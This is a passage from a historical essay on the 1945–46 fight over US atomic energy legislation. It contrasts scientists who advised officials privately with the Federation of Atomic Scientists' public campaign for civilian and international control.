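Truman's most urgent reason was that the project risked losing its staff. He told Congress that many of the people who ran the plants were preparing to leave, largely because they did not know what the government intended to do. Groves made the same argument on November 28 to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which McMahon chaired. He said that he was losing key people every day and could not offer them acceptable terms until Congress settled the policy. He called the situation at Los Alamos "very desperate." The laboratory had relied on about 3,500 enlisted men, many of them young scientists, and he could not keep the staff he needed in peacetime without housing for their families.

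The plants could not simply close and wait for a decision. A gun could be greased and put away, Groves explained, but nobody knew which parts of an atomic plant would need replacing after a shutdown. Restarting one might take six months and cost $5 million or $10 million, and its skilled workers might not come back. He wanted to keep the essential works running until a new commission had time to understand them. He had not prepared a budget for the next fiscal year because he had hoped that "some other agency" would do it. This does not suggest that he was trying to hold on to his command, though it also does not show whom he expected to run the new agency.

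The argument about staff was sound, but it supported passing any law quickly, not this bill in particular. When McMahon suggested that some scientists were leaving because they wanted more constructive work, Groves agreed and added that they had become academics because they liked the life. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson told the House committee that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field.

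Groves had a better argument for the commission's wide powers. He told the senators that the hardest part of making a bomb was producing the material, and that the same material could fuel a power plant or a weapon. "You cannot separate the peace and the war," he said. A nation with a civilian atomic industry would be only a short step from making bombs, and a spy could work out the production processes from very small samples. If this was right, whoever was responsible for the weapons also had to control the ore, the factories and any private use. Bush and Conant also testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Congress evidently accepted the point, since *The McMahon Bill*, another chapter of the Energy Department's history, describes the 1946 Act as giving the AEC a government monopoly.

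Groves also wanted a stockpile of bombs. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he wrote that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and world peace more likely. In November he told the Senate that a surprise atomic attack could inflict "5 or 10 Bull Runs on the first day of the war," a reference to the early Union defeat in the Civil War. He knew of no defense that could stop every bomb. Bush, who had wanted officers kept off the commission, shared some of this outlook. He told the House committee that in a "nationalistic world" all peoples would try to match the United States in atomic energy, and that the country had to be strong.

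The War Department could back the bill without rejecting international control. In September, Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, had told Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that he thoroughly agreed with Stimson's plan to approach Russia about limiting the bomb. Groves argued that the country would need domestic control regardless of any international agreement, so Congress could settle that first. The scientists who opposed the bill doubted that the two questions were so separate, because they feared that other nations would take a law built around military secrecy as a sign that the United States regarded atomic energy mainly as a weapon.

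Groves also thought that more eminent men would accept part-time posts. Bush and Conant were some evidence for this, since they had directed war research while keeping their peacetime posts. Royall and Marbury wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible, which explains the indefinite terms and the limits on removal. Groves's own experience made him value a free hand for the executive. Asked how long it would take to build a bomb again from nothing, he estimated two years with full authority and "freedom from interference by suggestions from lots of people," and thought it might take five to ten with interference.

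### Groves's objections to the McMahon bill

After McMahon introduced his rival bill in December, Groves opposed it on four grounds: its security provisions were weak, it gave the military too small a role, it required full-time commissioners, and it put atomic weapons in civilian custody.

The first version of the McMahon bill gave Groves a basis for his concern about security. It called for "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality" with related technical information, as quoted in Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*. But Groves had told the Senate that other nations could catch up in basic science in about two years if they made a serious effort, so by his own estimate, keeping basic science secret would have gained the country very little. The clause on technical information gave him more reason to worry, because he believed the real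 secrets were in how to build and operate the production plants.

He objected to civilian custody because he feared a surprise attack. He expected a future war to leave little time for deliberation, and transferring bombs between agencies would use some of it. Whether that delay was dangerous or a useful safeguard depended on how much one trusted the officers who would otherwise hold the bombs.

Full-time commissioners would probably have been less eminent, as he argued, but they could have supervised the administrator every day, which nine part-time members could not do.

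### Whether the bill meant military control

The May-Johnson bill would have moved atomic energy out of the Army to a commission appointed by the President. Even in Royall and Marbury's first draft, civilians had five of the nine seats. Groves told the Senate that the commission should be in "complete control of policy" and independent of every existing agency. McMahon presented the contest as one between military and civilian control, which was misleading about the bill as a whole but accurate about the dispute over custody of finished weapons.

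Critics were also suspicious of the bill's origin. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the Army backed the bill and helped draft it. But Bush and Conant were among those who reviewed the draft, and they argued against reserving seats for officers.

The stronger case against the bill rests on how its provisions would have worked together. If officers had filled the administrator and deputy posts, they would have controlled the daily work, the staff and most of the information that reached the commissioners. Part-time commissioners would have found it hard to overrule them. The President could not easily have replaced commissioners who deferred to the administrator, and secrecy would have kept outsiders from seeing what was happening. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge made this last point in a petition to May's committee, calling the commission and its administrator "virtually immune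 from outside criticism or review." They also pointed out that the bill directed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science but provided no way to enforce this.

In one respect the bill offered less civilian control than the wartime system. Groves had answered to Stimson, and Stimson to the President, who could have dismissed either of them. The bill's provisions meant to keep politicians out would also have weakened the authority of the President, the only elected civilian in that chain.

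Some of the critics' fears went beyond the text of the bill. They inferred from the clause about keeping the deputy informed that the administrator would be an Army officer and the deputy a Navy officer. The clause fits that arrangement, but any organization might want its second-in-command to know what its head is doing. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge said that the bill was designed to maintain military control over research. The bill permitted such control but did not require it, and Royall and Marbury's stated aim was to put experts in charge. The secrecy rules might have turned out mild or severe. Truman had asked the commission to interfere "as little as possible with private research," but the bill left that choice largely to the commission.

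Truman came to want a stricter rule, and in a February 1946 letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946) he asked for a commission composed exclusively of civilians. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) still required the director of the AEC's Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces, but that officer would run only one division, under five full-time civilian commissioners. The May-Johnson bill would have allowed officers to hold one or both of the top executive posts, but did not require it.

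## The case for advising from inside government

Three of the four members of the Scientific Panel publicly endorsed the May-Johnson bill in October 1945, while many scientists who had worked under them thought it dangerous. Both groups wanted international control of atomic energy. They disagreed about how a scientist should go about getting it. None of the advisers set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but their letters, memoranda and testimony imply something like this:

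1. A few officials decide what the country does with the bomb.
2. Those officials listen to colleagues they know and trust.
3. A scientist who attacks their policy in public loses that trust.
4. A scientist who wants a better policy therefore does most good by staying close to the officials and disagreeing in private.

Niels Bohr wrote in a memorandum for Roosevelt in July 1944 that "responsible statesmen alone" could judge what was politically possible. In a September 1944 note to Conant, Bush wrote that the two of them were not the President's normal advisers on postwar diplomacy, and that those who were should "insist upon giving their advice even if it is not called for" (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944, reproduced by Atomic Archive). Arthur Compton complained to his brother in October 1945 that some of "our scientific boys" had confused matters by "airing their views with Congressmen"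 (quoted in Drueding, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004, from the historian Barton Bernstein's *Four Physicists and the Bomb*).

Staying close to officials does no good unless the adviser tells them what he thinks and they can still change their minds when he does, but the argument leaves both conditions unstated.

### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and first heard about the bomb project in England. He soon concluded that the alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war and that an arms race would follow. Oppenheimer described Bohr's plan in a 1964 talk (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Meade, 2023). Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to consult Stalin while the two countries were still allies. Every country would have to open to the others whatever might threaten their security, and in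 return all of them would share in the industrial uses of atomic energy. Without an agreement, Bohr warned in the July memorandum, any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security." He quoted the passage in his 1950 open letter to the United Nations (*Bohr Letter to UN*).

Two friends took up Bohr's case. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, raised it with Churchill, and Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter raised it with Roosevelt. Even Bohr's admirers found him hard to follow, and Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, did little to prepare Churchill for their meeting, at which Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length in late August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged.

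In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. The *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control. Oppenheimer pointed out that Bohr had instead wanted a confidential approach to Stalin, and an announcement only if everyone agreed. A fuller text, Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also orders enquiries into Bohr's activities.

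On September 22 Roosevelt called in Bush, who recorded the conversation in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Bush came away believing Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would enforce with the bomb. That last idea was nearly the opposite of Bohr's and much closer to Roosevelt's. Roosevelt seemed less interested in the proposal than in how Frankfurter had learned of the project and whether Bohr was trustworthy. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr, and British officials later helped to clear him. But by Oppenheimer's account, the episode ended Bohr's communication with the President.

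An adviser could have taken this as an argument for working inside government, since Bohr got his meetings but had no standing with either leader and had come by a route that looked like a breach of security. But Bohr also did everything a private adviser was supposed to do. He kept the secret, deferred to statesmen and never embarrassed them. After the war he continued in the same way, giving his views to American officials in 1946 and 1948 "without raising the delicate matter publicly." He turned to the public only in June 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but doubted that it would have worked, because he knew of nothing in Stalin's behavior that gave "any shred of hope."

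### Bush, Conant and Stimson's proposal

Bush had the standing that Bohr lacked, but he found it hard to use at the September 22 meeting. Roosevelt talked of sharing atomic energy with Britain after the war. Bush thought that too close a partnership might damage relations with Russia, but Cherwell was in the room, and Bush felt "in no position whatever to state what was actually in my mind." He said only that the science would be published freely after the war and that he hoped the Russians would take part. Roosevelt also asked whether the bomb should be used on Japan, or tested in America and held as a threat. Few scientists ever had a better opening to discuss the bomb's use with a president, but Bush answered that the question, though it needed careful discussion, could wait, and Roosevelt agreed.

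Bush made up for some of this within days. On September 25, he told Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia into a secret effort and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years (second memo to Conant, Atomic Archive). He thought free scientific exchange would reduce the danger, and that an international agreement at least deserved careful study. Stimson seemed largely to agree. He doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain it, but he wanted to try, if only "to make the record complete," and he welcomed Bush's offer to draft a paper. That paper became the September 30 memorandum on secrecy and inspection. Burr notes that it also raised the possibility of far more powerful hydrogen bombs.

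The advice took almost a year to reach a president as a firm proposal. In May 1945 Stimson was still calling the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy with Moscow, and at Potsdam in July he asked Truman whether sharing the bomb with a police state was safe. He had changed his mind by September 11, when he argued in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that the bomb could not force the Soviet Union to liberalize, and that demanding liberalization first would only cause resentment. He warned that if America went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own bomb.

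Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, make a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of the others. France, China and the United Nations could join later, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a crowd of small nations seriously. He accepted that the offer might help Russia get the bomb a little sooner. But he believed that people become trustworthy only when others trust them, and he cared less about whether Russia took four years or twenty to get the bomb than about whether it was a willing partner by then.

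Stimson's recommendation is the best evidence for the advisers' strategy. Bush had been warning him about a secret arms race for a year, and Bohr's memoranda had passed to him after Roosevelt's death. Stimson credited neither man, and he may have been influenced more by what he saw of Soviet power at Potsdam and by Byrnes's plans to bargain with the bomb. Still, the Secretary of War recommended much of what his scientific advisers wanted, which outside pressure had not yet achieved.

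He put the plan to the Cabinet on September 21, his last day in office. The next morning the *New York Times* reported that Henry Wallace, now the Secretary of Commerce, had pleaded for giving the Soviets the atomic secret. The notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb* suggest that the story more likely came from Navy Secretary James Forrestal, who opposed Stimson's plan. If so, an official with ample access still thought it worth going to a newspaper. After finding in London that the Russians "don't scare," Byrnes took up a version of the plan in Moscow that December, but Truman disavowed the arrangement.

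### Oppenheimer, Stimson and Truman

Oppenheimer had been trying to persuade the same officials since the war ended. On August 17 he sent Stimson a letter on behalf of the Scientific Panel. His draft said the panel was "most doubtful" that even a much larger American lead in atomic weapons could help end war. Lawrence proposed saying instead that the country must stockpile bombs and could probably keep its supremacy for some years. The final letter mentioned neither stockpiling nor supremacy, so Oppenheimer had won that argument.

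He did less well with Byrnes. He told Byrnes, through Stimson's assistant Harrison, that the scientists preferred not to work on a hydrogen bomb unless the government ordered it as national policy. Byrnes was unmoved. Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket" when he met the Soviet foreign minister in London.

Stimson trusted Oppenheimer. On the day he retired, he asked Oppenheimer to sit with him while he had his hair cut, and told him as he left, "Now it is in your hands." But the influence Oppenheimer had through that friendship ended when Stimson left Washington that afternoon. Oppenheimer met Truman sometime that autumn, probably with Patterson, Stimson's successor. In the best-known account of the meeting, Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist."

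### Why the panel endorsed the bill

After Hiroshima the War Department asked the project's scientists to observe, in Szilard's words, "the greatest possible reserve," and for two months most of them did. During that time officials heard mostly from the advisers. Around October 9 Szilard brought copies of the May-Johnson bill to Chicago, and the Met Lab scientists met that evening to discuss it. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton had asked their staff to have faith in them and leave the legislation alone. Herbert Anderson, who was visiting from Los Alamos, wrote to William Higinbotham, chairman of the Los Alamos scientists' association, that his confidence in the four was shaken. Anderson preferred to think that "these worthy men were duped" and had never seen the text of the bill.

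On October 11 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release. It urged quick legislation to avoid delaying work, and called the bill "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration." According to Drueding, whose thesis draws heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement, the three men wanted to quiet the debate until the panel could meet the following week. Many of the younger scientists felt insulted by the telegram.

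Oppenheimer endorsed the bill partly because he wanted to move without delay from wartime to postwar management. In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* (1954), written while he was defending his security clearance, he said he had backed it as "an interim means" of doing so. He also told the House committee that a law would give international negotiations something to build on. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* described his support as halfhearted and reported his warning that total control should not be the "pattern for the future."

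He also seems to have relied more on his trust in the people behind the bill than on its text. In the week after the telegram, he told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, except that "you could do almost anything" under it and that a wise commission would have almost complete freedom. He could not say whether the commission would be wise. This is hard to reconcile with a telegram vouching for the care behind the bill. It was rumored at the time that Groves had briefed the panel orally without mentioning the possibility of military control. Drueding finds no proof of this, though she thinks it fits the panel's later behavior. An ordinary explanation fits just as well: Oppenheimer was in a hurry, and he knew that Bush and Conant had worked on the legislation and were testifying for it.

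The panel was also less united than the telegram suggested. Compton did not sign it and later criticized the security provisions before the House committee. Lawrence publicly endorsed the bill by signing, but the next day he wired Patterson at the War Department that he did not favor "certain provisions relating to control and security."

Oppenheimer told the Los Alamos staff that the bill was imperfect, that he and other advisers were working to improve it, and that public opposition would be counterproductive. He kept telephoning and telegraphing to calm them. They were more willing to listen than scientists elsewhere, partly because he had insisted during the war that they be free to discuss their work with one another. Even his brother Frank, also a physicist, declined to criticize the bill publicly, apparently out of deference to him. Staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict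 compartmentalization and had no such reason to be patient. Howard Curtis, an Oak Ridge physicist, said that a foreign scientist reading the bill would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way."

The staff at Los Alamos gradually stopped deferring as they began lobbying for themselves. In November, after resigning as director, Oppenheimer told them that he would have liked to speak to them earlier but could not "as a Director." By then he had testified at a second day of House hearings, which May had allowed largely because of the scientists' protests. The public opposition Oppenheimer had discouraged therefore also gave him and Compton a chance to put their reservations on record.

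### Silence and shared premises

Szilard had a low opinion of people who stayed quiet to protect their position. In *Reminiscences* (1968) he recalled that Germans he knew around 1933 had reasoned that opposing the Nazis would do little good, and that "I would just lose my influence." He was not speaking of the atomic advisers, and the comparison would be unfair to them in most respects. But the reasoning has the same weakness in both cases, because a person who always saves their influence for a more important occasion may never use it.

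Lawrence also had a material interest in good relations with the Army. In September 1945 he asked Groves for a written commitment to his laboratory's postwar program. Groves did not answer until October 15, and said only that the subsidy needed more study. Lawrence's request was still pending when he signed the telegram. There is no evidence of a bargain, and his message to Patterson the next day suggests there wasn't one. It may matter more that Lawrence made "very drastic and successful efforts" to stop members of his laboratory from expressing opinions at all, according to a complaint by the physicist Bernard Peters that December.

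The advisers could reply that they did dissent, and that inside government was the right place to do it. Bush and Conant complained in July, months before anyone in Chicago saw the bill. This is a fair answer to the charge of cowardice, though the objectionable secrecy provisions were still in the bill in October. It is a weaker answer to the colleagues they asked to wait. Anderson had no way to tell whether an adviser was arguing hard in private or had given in, because either kind would have told him to be patient.

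Another worry is that advisers come to see things as officials do. Drueding thinks the senior scientists' trust in the military came from years of working with it, and she notes that Oppenheimer scolded the younger ones before Congress for their distrust. She is harder on him than Smith, who called him "a very helpful elder statesman" to the movement. Bush had shown a similar outlook in 1944, when he assured Roosevelt that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists no longer seemed inclined to take their ideas outside the project. But officials choose their advisers, and they may have chosen men who already thought this way. Lawrence needed little persuading, since two days after the first bomb test he was urging Harrison to have Groves promoted.

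Compton defended the advisers' attitude on principle. He held that scientists who spoke on political questions should make clear that they spoke as citizens, because their expertise did not cover politics. The Scientific Panel had said much the same about itself in June while recommending the bomb's use. Drueding objects that the panel's members saw no contradiction in giving political advice when officials invited them to. The objection is sound as far as competence goes, since being invited by the Secretary of War does not make a physicist better at judging Japanese or Soviet intentions.

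### The scientists who withdrew

Joseph Rotblat and Norbert Wiener disagreed with both the advisers and their younger critics, who assumed that a scientist could keep doing weapons work while arguing about how the government used it. Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* explains why he left Los Alamos. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944, he recalled, he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Soviets. Personal reasons aside, he asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

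Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and had no part in the bomb. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter *A Scientist Rebels*, in which he refused to send a wartime paper to a researcher working on guided missiles. He argued that the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He would not publish work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

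Their objection is stronger than the complaint about silence because it applies even to an adviser who speaks frankly and keeps his independence. Officials can accept the weapon and ignore the advice, as Byrnes did in August 1945. The adviser's work adds to their power whether or not he persuades them.

Neither withdrawal slowed a weapons program. Rotblat had to keep his reasons to himself, so his departure did not set an example at the time. Wiener's letter made the question public, but missile research went on without him. Leaving did give Rotblat independence, which he used later. He moved into medical physics and in 1957 helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately and took ideas home to their governments. This was a return to private counsel, but without building weapons for the people he was advising. He shared the Nobel Peace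 Prize with the conferences in 1995.

The usual reply to Rotblat and Wiener is that resigning leaves the work to less scrupulous people. That matters only if the scrupulous people who stay change something. By the end of 1945, the most important change the advisers could point to was in the views of Stimson, who retired ten days after proposing his approach to Moscow.

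## The case for a public campaign and the Federation of Atomic Scientists

Stimson's proposal to Truman was secret, so most of the younger scientists had no way of knowing that private advice might have moved him. They knew that the Chicago papers had changed nothing, and that in October 1945 their own leaders had endorsed the War Department's bill. They decided to go to Congress and the voters. Pieced together from their statements and their methods, the argument for doing so was:

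1. Officials had ignored scientists' private warnings.
2. The bomb affected everyone, so the public and its representatives should settle atomic policy.
3. They could not settle it sensibly without some basic facts that scientists knew and most people did not.
4. Anyone who learned those facts would come to favor civilian control at home and international control abroad.
5. Scientists should therefore teach the facts as widely as possible and campaign for the policies that followed from them.

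### The evidence in autumn 1945

The campaigners had good reason to feel ignored, and would have been surer of it had they known how Churchill reacted to Bohr. He suggested confining Bohr, or at least making him see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). Some officials, however, had heard the case for a demonstration of the bomb and rejected it. This does little to weaken the argument for going public, because voters can put pressure on officials who disagree as well as on those who haven't heard the case.

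Atomic policy was a public question because Congress had to pass a law. Yet May closed the first House hearings after one day, having heard only Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant. Drueding finds that the scientists' protests also reflected a broader worry that if atomic energy stayed a military secret, voters could not judge what the government did with it, and officials would have ever more reason to decide in private. This was the campaigners' safest premise, because it would hold even if they were wrong about the Russians.

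They also had facts that the public lacked. After the surrender, Groves claimed that the Soviets would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and congressmen told scientists to design a defense, according to *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Higinbotham and Schletter, 2015), a collection of the Los Alamos chairman's memoirs and letters published by his daughter. The Los Alamos scientists answered that another country could have a bomb "within a few years" and that no defense could stop every attacker.

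The campaigners had much less evidence that informed people would agree with them. They relied mostly on the fact that they agreed with each other, and Drueding suspects that they generalized from it, perhaps naively. But besides knowing physics, many of them had spent years resenting the Army's secrecy, which may also explain their agreement. Groves and Bush knew as much about the bomb as almost anyone, and both supported the May-Johnson bill. Even so, Einstein (1947) wrote in a January fund-raising letter that "an informed citizenry will act for life and not death."

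### From the site associations to the Federation

The movement took shape during the two months of silence that the War Department requested after Hiroshima. Drueding traces the request to Groves and thinks Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. The request kept the scientists out of the newspapers, but they still met.

About sixty people met at Los Alamos on August 20 and agreed to form an organization. They were unsure whether it should also look after scientists' welfare, but within days they had settled on international control as its only issue. On August 30 about five hundred scientists and engineers overwhelmingly approved a motion to create the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. It declared that scientists had special social responsibilities "by virtue of their special knowledge," though only "in certain spheres." They elected Higinbotham chairman, to his surprise. He thought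 people trusted him because he was a "team worker" without Szilard's strong beliefs.

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago followed in September, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). Its members included Franck, Szilard and Farrington Daniels, the laboratory director who had run the July poll, so the movement included senior scientists as well as junior staff. Oak Ridge had separate groups for the research scientists at Clinton Laboratories and for the engineers and production scientists. The two groups combined in June 1946, according to the UC San Diego Library.

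The May-Johnson bill gave these groups a reason to work together. By October 15 several of their members were running an informal headquarters from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. On October 31 people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory met there in the city to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Only six of the twenty-three delegates at its Washington office that November were thirty-five or older. The best-connected scientists, including Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Conant, stayed out of the federation.

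Accounts of the Federation give different founding dates because they refer to different events. Drueding uses October 31, when the laboratory groups gathered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives November 1945, when the new body began its work. SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016), an archival record, gives 1946 and describes a federation of seven associations. The 1946 date refers to the enlarged organization, which elected Higinbotham its first chairman in January of that year.

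The campaigners had also set up a partner organization, the Federation of American Scientists, which was open to all scientists and engineers. The Federation of Atomic Scientists merged with it and took its name. By then the movement had already spread beyond the bomb project. Staff from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made up most of the Association of Cambridge Scientists, founded in late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946*.

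The Federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and about 3,000 at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. It was a small lobby compared with a labor union, but its members included a large share of the people who understood the subject. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who joined soon after arriving from England in 1947, was amazed that its leader was not "Sir Somebody-Something."

### Lobbying, teaching and fund-raising

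Higinbotham offered to spend a year managing the Washington office. He and his colleagues visited congressmen, talked to reporters and lectured to local groups. They also ran "physics for senators," lessons in basic atomic science, because they believed that a senator who understood chain reactions could write a sensible law on atomic energy. Many in government were less impressed, and even after months in Washington the scientists were often told they could not discuss policy because they were not senators.

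To reach voters, the Federation joined eleven civilian groups in November 1945 to form the National Committee on Atomic Information. *National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012) lists among its partners the American Federation of Labor, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women. This gave a few thousand scientists access to organizations with far larger memberships. The committee, which had fourteen staff by the summer of 1946, supplied speakers, discussion guides and cheap pamphlets. Its newsletter had a circulation of ten thousand in April 1946, and by June it had sold thirty thousand copies of one leaflet, *Education for Survival*.

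The member groups then did much of the campaigning themselves. The League of Women Voters put civilian and international control at the top of its two-year agenda. Young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's atomic energy hearings at a summer conference with three hundred delegates. These examples show that the message spread, but not how many people it persuaded.

The Chicago group started its own periodical, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in December 1945. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, was its founding editor (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) and could now argue for international control in an editorial in every issue. The *Bulletin* served both scientists and lay readers and had a circulation of about sixteen thousand by the end of its first year.

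The campaigners used the commercial media too. They hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and placed articles under prominent scientists' names in magazines from *Collier's* to *The Rotarian*. The actress Donna Reed wrote to her former high-school science teacher, Edward Tompkins, who now worked at Oak Ridge, and their correspondence led to a Hollywood film about the bomb. The Federation advised the producers but would not endorse the film, because its members objected to the parts that were made up.

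All this cost more than the Federation could raise. It spent $23,368 from January to August 1946 and ended the summer $10,000 in debt. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Einstein, raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal in May 1946, more than four times what the Federation spent in those eight months.

The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein* credits Szilard and Einstein with creating the committee. Drueding finds its origin unclear but thinks the idea came from a visit to Einstein by Daniel Melcher, the National Committee's director, and Harold Oram, a professional fund-raiser. Oram had estimated that a drive headed by a famous scientist could raise $20,000 a month.

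The Federation could not use this money because the Emergency Committee was tax-exempt and the Federation lobbied Congress. Most of it went to the *Bulletin* and the National Committee. Some of the Federation's leaders wanted to seek tax-exempt status too, but its member associations refused. Tax-exempt status would have required them to stop lobbying for particular bills and to give both sides of every question in their educational work. In December 1946 the Federation instead founded a separate educational body, which started with $13,600 from the Emergency Committee. The tax rules made the campaigners account for teaching and advocacy separately, though their arguments usually mixed the two.

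### Whether the facts dictated the policy

The campaigners summed up their message in three phrases: no secret, no defense, world control. Everyone in the Los Alamos discussions agreed on them except Edward Teller, who objected that the third was a political conclusion, not a technical one. Szilard answered, as Higinbotham later heard it, that nobody should shout "fire" in a crowded theater without telling people where the exits are.

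The press made Teller's objection more rudely. In October 1945 the *New York Times* wrote that an atomic scientist had no more authority on foreign policy than an "intelligent doctor or carpenter." TIME's *The Atomic Age* described scientists rushing from their laboratories as if they were "the world's guilty men," and said some even talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown. In March 1946 Elmer Davis, who had run the wartime Office of War Information, reviewed the movement's book *One World or None*. He found the scientists convincing in their own field but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics."

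The campaigners replied that their work had given them a duty to speak. Rabinowitch and two Chicago colleagues wrote in *Life* that scientists had helped mankind take its first step into a new world and so had "the responsibility of warning and advising." But a duty to warn doesn't make someone competent to advise. Szilard's analogy of shouting "fire" obscures this difference, because a person who shouts "fire" can usually see the exits, while no physicist in 1945 could know whether the Soviet Union would accept inspection.

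If other countries could build the bomb within a few years, as the scientists claimed, the United States could not base a lasting policy on secrecy. The case against relying on air defense was just as strong. Higinbotham knew that the best defenses in Europe had shot down about ten percent of attacking bombers. A force that loses a tenth of its aircraft on every raid has only about a third of them left after ten raids, which can stop a conventional bombing campaign. But an atomic attack might need only one raid. If a hundred aircraft each carried one atomic bomb, ninety would get through, and even a defense that stopped ninety percent would let ten through.

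On those two points the *Times* was wrong to treat physicists as no better qualified than carpenters. A foreign policy that assumed a fifteen-year monopoly depended on a technical forecast, and the scientists' forecast was better. Any international agreement would also have to assume that inspectors could detect secret bomb production, and the scientists could say whether that was true.

The case for world control also needed political premises. One was that fear of retaliation would not keep the peace. Higinbotham had doubted this in July. For a day or more after the first test, he feared that the Soviet Union might "blow us off the map." Then he reasoned that Stalin would gain nothing by destroying American cities he could not occupy. This judgment about Stalin's motives suggested that world control and annihilation were not the only possibilities. The campaigners also had to assume that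 governments could agree on a system of control and make it work, since "no secret" and "no defense" were reasons to want an agreement but did not make one more likely.

Civilian control at home followed even less directly from the physics. The scientists had firsthand knowledge of one part of the question, the effect of secrecy on research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes Enrico Fermi, who had signed the telegram supporting the May-Johnson bill, as warning that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was "free and outside of control." This was expert testimony, but it came from people who would have to work under the rules. The Chicago group took legal questions to Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, so they evidently did not think physics qualified them to judge everything in the bill.

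The Emergency Committee was less careful. In November 1946 it began a campaign to raise $1,000,000 to teach the public six "statements of fact," according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). Drueding considers only the first three to be technical.

| Statement, in condensed wording | Could physicists settle it? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bombs can now be cheap and numerous, and will grow more destructive | Largely | The American and Soviet arsenals grew to tens of thousands of weapons, some of them hydrogen bombs |
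| 2. There is no military defense, and none is likely | Yes, as far as interception goes | No country can reliably stop a large missile attack |
| 3. Other nations can rediscover the secret processes | Yes | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies |
| 4. Preparing for atomic war is futile and would ruin the social order | No | The United States prepared for decades and kept its elected government; people still dispute whether this prevented a war |
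| 5. If war breaks out, atomic bombs will be used and will destroy civilization | Only the physical damage | The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using them; the great powers have not fought another world war |
| 6. The only solution is international control and, in the end, the abolition of war | No | Governments never adopted it, and no atomic war has followed so far |

A flier for the committee described six points much like these as "accepted by all atomic scientists," although Teller had refused to endorse world control as a technical finding. Such overstatement damaged the scientists' credibility. When Einstein said in 1947 that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth, TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) remarked that the estimate was "not scientifically checkable" and that the scientists offered little else to show that world government was realistic.

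Compton, who wanted scientists to make clear when they spoke only as citizens, did not do so himself in his introduction to *One World or None*, where he wrote that mankind faced a "clear choice" between reorganizing society on a world basis and catastrophic conflict. Davis, another critic, offered no solution of his own. It would have been more useful to identify the political step in the scientists' argument and dispute it, as Teller had done in August 1945.

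Some campaigners eventually accepted Teller's distinction. In May 1948 four members of the Federation's educational offshoot proposed sorting its officials' public statements into scientific facts, matters in dispute and personal opinions. Officials would have to label disputed claims and opinions as such, and make clear that they were not speaking for the organization when they made them. They could still have said "no secret" and "no defense" on its behalf, but not "world control."

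## How much the scientists' campaign shaped the Atomic Energy Act

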